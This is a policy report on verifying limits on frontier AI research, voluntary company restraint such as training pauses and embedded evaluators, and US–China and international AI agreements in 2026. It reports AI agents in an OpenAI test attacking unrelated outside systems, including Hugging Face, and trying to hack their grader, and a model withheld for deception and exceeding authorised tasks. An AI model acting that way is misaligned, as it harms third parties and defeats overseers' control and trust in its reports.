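*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Aaron Scher, the lead author of that draft agreement, lists 28 methods governments might use to check the agreement's research ban. It sorts them into four groups and informally ranks those in each group, weighing how well they might work against their cost, difficulty and intrusion on privacy.

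| Purpose | Methods | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblower channels | Sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | AI tools that review code | Secure, controlled workplaces |
| Checking declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Letting chips run only approved models |
| Keeping dangerous abilities from spreading | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Securing existing methods and data |

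Governments could set up whistleblower channels, interviews and intelligence gathering fairly easily. They could also require several employees at each company to sign statements that no banned research was going on, which would be cheap but would not stop a capable cheat. Most of the methods for checking chips need much more development. Five of the 28 methods, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not really checks, but Scher includes them because they would give other countries more confidence.

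Several of the methods have precedents. The US government has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who reported financial wrongdoing, and it has kept inspectors permanently at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No member has demanded such an inspection, so it is hard to say how a government would react to one.

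AI research is harder to monitor than hardware partly because it needs so few chips. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A new training method is also easier to hide than a building, since it may be only a few lines of code that a researcher can remember.

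Still, a ban could slow research a great deal even with imperfect checks. Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need bigger computers to find out which ones are worth using. Inspectors who reviewed the training runs on all the large declared clusters might notice an undisclosed method. Probably only tens of thousands of people worldwide can do this research at present. Most would obey a law against it, and investors would leave. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

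Automation could remove much of this advantage. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it each year. With 200 people, the chance somebody reports it in a year is 87 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people know, it is about 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Scher thinks secret data centres will be the hardest problem, especially once AI can do research without human experts. He would try to prevent the development or spread of such systems, but AI companies are already using AI for a growing share of their research.

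Checks on research also reveal more about people than the other checks do. Inspectors might read private code, record what employees do on their work computers and question them about colleagues. Scher warns that a government could misuse these powers to suppress legitimate science or political opponents. Machines could screen first and pass only suspicious cases to a person, but someone would have to check that they were screening for the right things.

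### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Fujimoto and Benz, who write mainly about military AI, cite three differences between nuclear weapons and AI from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons require large physical plants, while AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories. AI also changes much faster, so the technology may have changed before negotiators finish.

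Private ownership is the easiest of these to answer. Companies run many nuclear power stations, and governments make them keep records and admit inspectors. Companies in countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put them at a disadvantage, so the United States and other nuclear-armed countries offered to open their own civilian plants to inspectors too. The United States and China could likewise accept the same checks on their leading AI developers.

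A more serious difference is that a model, unlike a bomb, can be stolen without going missing and then copied any number of times. Supporters of checks reply that training and mass use still need thousands of chips. Checks on chips help with models that nobody has built yet, but they can't recall a model once its weights have spread, so limits on copying would have to work before a dangerous model existed.

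AI is also far more widely useful than enriched uranium. A country can run most of its economy without nuclear technology, but companies in every industry use AI chips. Baker and colleagues would therefore check only very large amounts of compute. This would spare most businesses, but it would also miss more and more of the danger, as the table of shrinking clusters shows.

Critics add that there is no agreed threshold at which AI becomes dangerous. Physicists can estimate how much plutonium a bomb needs, but experts disagree about which AI models could cause a catastrophe. Inspectors could confirm that a company had stayed under a compute limit without knowing whether its model was safe. Fujimoto and Benz note that researchers cannot yet look inside a model and produce evidence of danger that all experts would accept.

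Arms treaties have often worked with clear limits that were disputed or somewhat arbitrary. Some critics think a bomb could need as little as an eighth of the material the IAEA assumes. The 1987 INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, although a missile with a range of 499 kilometres is almost as dangerous as one with a range of 500. The harder problem for AI is that the right compute limit keeps falling, whereas the properties of plutonium don't change. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to revise its limits without a new treaty each time.

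Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for binding limits on military AI and suggest starting with measures that make each side's activities more visible. Baker expected governments to accept less cost and intrusion from checks on AI than from checks on nuclear weapons, because they considered AI less urgent, though he thought this might change as the risks grew.

### What governments could check now

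Governments with access to a few factories could check a cap on new AI chips within a year or two. They could also confirm that the largest known data centres were switched off. Checking limits on what a working data centre may train will probably require better equipment, and until that exists inspectors would depend heavily on employees willing to talk. Nobody can yet promise to find small hidden clusters or secret research, so a ban on either would work mainly by discouraging people from trying.

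Nuclear inspection took decades to mature, but the table suggests that AI inspectors may have only a few years before clusters too small for satellites to detect become important. That is a good reason to start counting chips before agreeing on what else to limit. If the world's AI compute kept quadrupling every year, a register of new chips started today would cover three quarters of all compute after one year and 94 percent after two, even if inspectors found no older chips. They would still have to look for older chips, since even 1 percent of today's stock is about 200,000 chips, enough to train a frontier model.

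## What AI companies have held back

No treaty yet limits how many chips a company may use or what it may train, so most of the restraint on frontier AI has come from the companies themselves. They have written rules for when they would stop, and in 2026 some of them delayed or withheld models. But a company can hold back a release without slowing its research, and outsiders usually can't see how fast it is developing the next model.

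### The 2023 letter and the rules that followed

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people, including Elon Musk, signed its open letter. No leading developer agreed to stop. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next model, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

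Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during those six months, but releases alone don't show whether the letter worked. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. However, he was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter, not agreeing to its request.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying the 2023 models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

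TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it yet, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Delaying the release probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. All of these policies were voluntary, and each company could change its own.

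Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* examines a promise in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which sorted models into safety levels. Anthropic promised to define each level, with tests to warn that a model was approaching it, by the time it reached the level below. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied level 3 protections because the model might help a novice make a biological weapon, but it had not published the detailed warning tests for level 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

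Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. The new policy kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

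OpenAI had given itself a similar exception in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own protections stronger than that developer's.

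Conditional restraint can keep a limit in place, as in the repeated game, but only if both sides have accepted the limit. OpenAI's rivals had not accepted its thresholds, so its clause gave them little reason to hold back and mostly gave OpenAI a reason to abandon its own restraint.

### The calls of September 2026

Concern rose sharply in the summer of 2026. In July, during a test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Late that month, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a way to slow development, according to Ghaffary and Metz in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*. In September, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told employees that the company might slow down,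 perhaps together with other companies, though some might refuse.

In his 12 September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had made him fear what a more capable group of agents could do. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over computers across the internet. He called for pacing but ruled out a halt to training. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make models safer.

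Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so they could check what it was doing during training as well as afterwards. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Amodei thought this agreement could take the form of a ban on plainly dangerous uses, joint testing, a speed limit on self-improving AI, or a general slowdown or pause. He thought a pause unlikely in the near future because governments could not easily verify it.

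Anthropic committed itself only to admitting outside evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Musk at first replied only "Dario is right" (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins."

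These endorsements committed the three men to little. None of them named a training run he would postpone or a date by which he would act, and Musk's second comment came close to ruling out the slower research that Amodei had asked for.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives representing Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

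Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the one-page text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
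3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether Congress should later turn it into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and testing method.

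None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company can build its next model. By Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, the accord committed Anthropic and OpenAI to almost nothing new, since two weeks earlier they had promised to admit outside evaluators. It may have committed Meta and xAI to more. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the companies' acceptance of responsibility as the achievement.

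### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have gone furthest towards keeping their promise of outside evaluation. In October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun work with access like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

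This falls short of Amodei's essay, which proposed that evaluators publish their main findings without editorial control by the company. The blogger Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company is providing full employee-like access, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security applies here too, though the security risk comes from competitors rather than enemy armies.

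Evaluators may also hesitate to criticise a company that can end their access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies let it use their models for free. It has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In a separate review, which it began before the embedded team started, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

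### Models and findings kept from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. These organisations could use it to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore gave defenders some time, but it delayed public access to a model of this class by only about two months.

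OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents the decision as an example of pacing. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have withheld it even if it cared only about sales. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

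Anthropic and OpenAI have also held back research findings. Their AI models helped find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted the research paused, but the companies did not announce a pause.

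All three decisions limited what outsiders could use, but the developer could still use the model or the findings itself. A model that is too dangerous to sell may be very useful for building the next one.

### Pauses in development

Companies have also slowed development itself, though for shorter periods. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and expand monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer but continued smaller ones, partly to collect evidence that the large one would be safe.

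In September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a "real competitive cost" but gives no figure for it.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

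| What the company held back | For how long | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| The first Claude, 2022 | About seven months | Release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | About two months, until a similar model came out | Release |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release, August 2026 | Two weeks | Development |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, September 2026 | 11 days | Development |
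| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; successor came out in November 2026 | Release |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Development |

Even the longest pause in development is small compared with the recent acceleration. If a company progresses twice as fast as it used to but stops completely for six weeks, it still makes as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it once made in 92. Anthropic's pause was also only partial, since it delayed pretraining but could still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning.

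Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it.

### Did anyone slow down?

The companies that had called for pacing in September kept releasing models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the same month. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Developers had probably done much of the work on these models before September, so the releases are weak evidence about how fast they worked afterwards.

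The best evidence about development is METR's review of Anthropic, which found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up on a general capability index. METR saw three unreleased models. One had finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. Anthropic was therefore completing new models at about the time Amodei published his essay.

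That does not mean Anthropic broke a promise, since Amodei had said pacing would not halt training. METR also measured progress over a whole year, and only about seven weeks of that period came after the essay. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's work at the company ended on 29 October. A year of data could only place the speed-up between 1.5 and 2.8 times, so seven weeks of data could not reveal a modest slowdown. METR made its estimate before Anthropic announced its main delays.

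More worryingly, the review suggests that Anthropic may have crossed a danger threshold in its own rules. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though it was very unsure of the figure. Anthropic's scaling policy treats a "dramatic acceleration" of research by AI as a danger threshold, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised in a reply reproduced by ETV Bharat that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

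There is no comparable outside review of OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI's own figures suggest that AI is doing more of its research too. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that when OpenAI's agents were given tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, they completed 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

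In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and broader pacing of the frontier. For the speed limit, he suggests requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety research.

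The effect of a wait depends on how quickly a company can build models. If each model has to help build the next, and can begin only after the wait, the largest number of generations in a year is

365 ÷ (days to build a model + days of waiting).

| Days to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 37 | 15 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

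The spacing in the first row is close to that of the unreleased models METR saw. At that pace, a 14-day wait means about a quarter fewer generations, though the real loss would be smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If AI could build its successor in a day, the same wait would mean over 90% fewer generations. Anthropic's rule therefore slows the company little now, and would matter most in the future that Amodei fears, when following it would also slow the company most.

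The exemption for safety research could weaken the rule. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it better at research, so someone would have to decide which projects count as safety research. An embedded evaluator could check those decisions, but only with access to the projects.

### Competitors, investors and the law

A company that wants to slow down still does not know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits when he released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. The limits would be based on perplexity, which is loss expressed on a different scale, and on other tests. Developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well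 enough.

The proposal did not settle what "well enough" would mean, how to measure it or who would verify it (International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026)). Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals also restrain different things. A perplexity limit mainly restrains pretraining, while a waiting period restrains the use of new models in research. A company ahead in one area could give up less by accepting a limit on the other.

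Investors are another source of pressure, because they have paid for rapid growth. In its prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a value above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. So far, shareholders have not clearly punished restraint. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its delay. But share prices can move for many reasons on a single day, and six weeks is a short time to go without a new model.

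Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. American law lets a company pause alone, but forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to withhold better products looks much like a cartel. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big carmakers for agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an engineers' association, which had argued that price competition between its members would endanger the public.

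On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, and the November releases make it harder to argue that the companies carried one out. The suit could still discourage the private talks that an effective agreement would need.

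Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, but Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators about what companies may discuss. Altman is right that a company acting alone can test its models, admit evaluators or pause without a waiver. The legal risk is greatest for a joint limit on the rate of progress, which is the part of Amodei's plan that would slow the industry most. Congress could avoid this risk by imposing the same limit on every company, since the companies would not have to agree on it among themselves.

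### Whose interests does pacing serve?

Critics think the calls for pacing are convenient for the companies making them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that racing for market share is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company was also preparing to sell shares and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. Karpf argues that such a company should not set the pace for everyone. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, fears that rules for frontier developers would let established companies keep out newcomers, who cannot afford enough lawyers. China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

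The leading company gains if every company stops where it is. It can also withhold a release without serious loss when it has better models in reserve, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. A company that warns that its product is extraordinarily powerful is also advertising it.

Self-interest explains the pauses in training less well than it explains the speeches. Anthropic delayed its next model while Google kept releasing new ones. If it had wanted only to freeze its lead, it would have waited for a law that bound its rivals too. OpenAI stopped training twice without any promise that others would do the same. Both companies may also have had commercial reasons, because another attack like the one on Hugging Face could bring lawsuits, strict regulation and lost customers. A safety pause that also protects the business still slows development, and the company is more likely to repeat it.

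The companies have given up relatively little so far. The pauses in development lasted from 11 days to six weeks, and outsiders can't tell how much of that time the companies would have lost to security repairs anyway. No company is known to have lost its place among the leading companies because of a pause. Anthropic's delay will become a harder test if, in January, its security is still not good enough and a competitor has moved ahead.

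## What governments have agreed about AI

A government can slow every company in its territory at once, so that none falls behind a domestic rival by being careful. In the autumn of 2026, governments and lawmakers announced or proposed several measures on AI. Only one, a bill in the US Congress, would halt the development of more advanced models.

| Measure | What it would limit | Status in early December 2026 |
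|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Nothing; the two governments exchange information | Both governments agreed to it in September |
| US-China understanding on military decisions | Use | A US official announced it in November; no written text |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | No fixed limit; mainly promises on testing and reporting | Six countries and ten companies signed in November |
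| UN framework on AI risks | Undecided | The Secretary-General asked for it in November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development | In Congress since September; not law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Single models, if a court agrees | Anthropic says it will rewrite part of the draft |

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The US and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. In May 2026, President Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue.

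The United States and China settled some of the details of their AI dialogue in Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that talks were to be held by November and that the two governments would set up a channel for serious incidents. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks are not limited to machines far more capable than people. Neither government has said which incidents would count as serious or what it would have to tell the other.

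Even a vague channel could help. If AI agents escaped from an American test and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the US government could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Xiao Qian, one of the Tsinghua scholars, worries that governments will increasingly mistake such malfunctions for deliberate attacks.

The agreement does not slow AI development. Trump told reporters as the summit ended that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because they were behind. Yet during the same visit he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*).

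On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This exchange could be a useful first step, because any later limit based on a model's abilities would need tests that both governments trusted. But it would not oblige either government to block a model that fails the tests.

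Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first description would cover a single drone strike, but the second might not.

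VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a more general remark by Xi, who told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). That day, the two leaders and President Putin did declare in writing that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought (News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)).

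The Shenzhen understanding limits only how armies use AI. Both countries may build systems as capable as they like and let those systems choose targets, as long as a person takes part in the decision. A commander who approves a machine's list of a hundred targets in one minute has arguably taken part. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's advice. An outsider would also find it very hard to tell whether a person had made the decision.

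Both governments continued to compete in the meantime. In late September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

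Trump also said after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. At the summit, he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Perhaps he meant that each country should write its own rules, but he did not name any rule he would accept.

### The Paris Call and the UN request

On 9 November President Macron of France brought governments, companies and researchers together, partly by video, to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The meeting ended with the Paris Call. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries signed, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the meeting. The Call therefore has the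 support of two leading developers, but not of the two governments that could regulate most frontier AI development.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to tell the public about their models' known risks, let independent experts test the models, and build in ways to interrupt them. Governments and companies promised to develop a common approach to testing, put non-sensitive results in a public collection, and warn each other of serious incidents. Governments also plan secure channels for whistleblowers, which Scher ranked first among ways of finding secret AI projects.

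The Paris Call asks for outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no common limit on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. A developer could test a model, find it dangerous, publish the result and continue training without breaking any of these promises. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, which suggests that even the testing may vary a good deal. Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

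Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot impose one. Meeting the deadline is possible, since negotiators finished the land mine ban in little more than a year, but they did so without the United States, Russia and China. An AI framework without the United States and China would leave out nearly all frontier development.

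### Proposed American laws

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with specified "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover models already in use. If so, it would go well beyond the draft treaty's pause on future models, and the companies' customers would probably oppose it too.

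In November Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would forbid recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. METR thinks this activity is responsible for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Lawmakers would have to decide what counts as recursive self-improvement, because engineers at AI companies already have models write much of their code, including code for training the next model.

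Anthropic's draft is much milder. The company had been circulating it confidentially in Congress when Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

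Sanders and Casar would stop companies from building certain systems even without proof that they were dangerous, whereas Anthropic's draft would let a company proceed unless the government proved that a disaster was imminent. Experts disagree about which models could cause a catastrophe, so the government would often fail to prove this. It would have particular trouble if a model's main danger was that it would help to build a more dangerous one. Amodei later proposed a waiting period before companies use new models in research, which would address that danger more directly.

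American officials have already restricted a model without a new law. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and that the company withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release. By November Anthropic was releasing newer versions of both. A government can therefore act quickly on a single company, but this order only limited who could have the models and did not stop Anthropic from developing more.

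### Does a bigger lead make a deal more likely?

McGuire's advice to negotiate only after convincing China that it cannot catch up has some support inside the Trump administration. In May Bessent said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding 2026), a brief from the conservative Heritage Foundation, also urged Trump not to trade away American leverage on technology.

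Some evidence for this view comes from China. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in September that powerful AI in the hands of "certain nations and organizations" could find software weaknesses on a large scale. He called this a serious risk to China's infrastructure and referred to Anthropic and OpenAI (KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). An analyst in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thinks Beijing has a real incentive to agree on rules about misuse and cyberattacks because it fears that American companies will build such tools and keep them from China.

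But a country in the lead also has less reason to sign an agreement. In September, Trump said of sharing technology, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also gave the US lead as his reason for not slowing AI development.

A simple calculation helps to separate these two effects. Suppose the winner of the race gets everything of value, unless the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing. Each country will then accept a deal only if its share of the benefits is at least

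its own estimate of its chance of winning × chance of no catastrophe.

| What the two countries believe | Share the US needs | Share China needs | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of winning; 20% risk of catastrophe | 40% | 40% | Yes |
| Both give the US a 90% chance; 20% risk | 72% | 8% | Yes, on American terms |
| The US gives itself 90%, China gives itself 40%; 20% risk | 72% | 32% | No |
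| The same disagreement; 40% risk | 54% | 24% | Yes |

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that both sides would keep the deal and could divide the benefits as they liked. It would be hard to write a limit on training that gives one country 72 percent of the benefits. Still, the table suggests that countries can reach an agreement when one is ahead, if both see the lead the same way, and that they fail to agree when both are confident of their own chances. McGuire's plan would work by lowering China's estimate of its chances, but it would also lead Washington to demand more, and Salib doubts that China would ever accept being permanently second.

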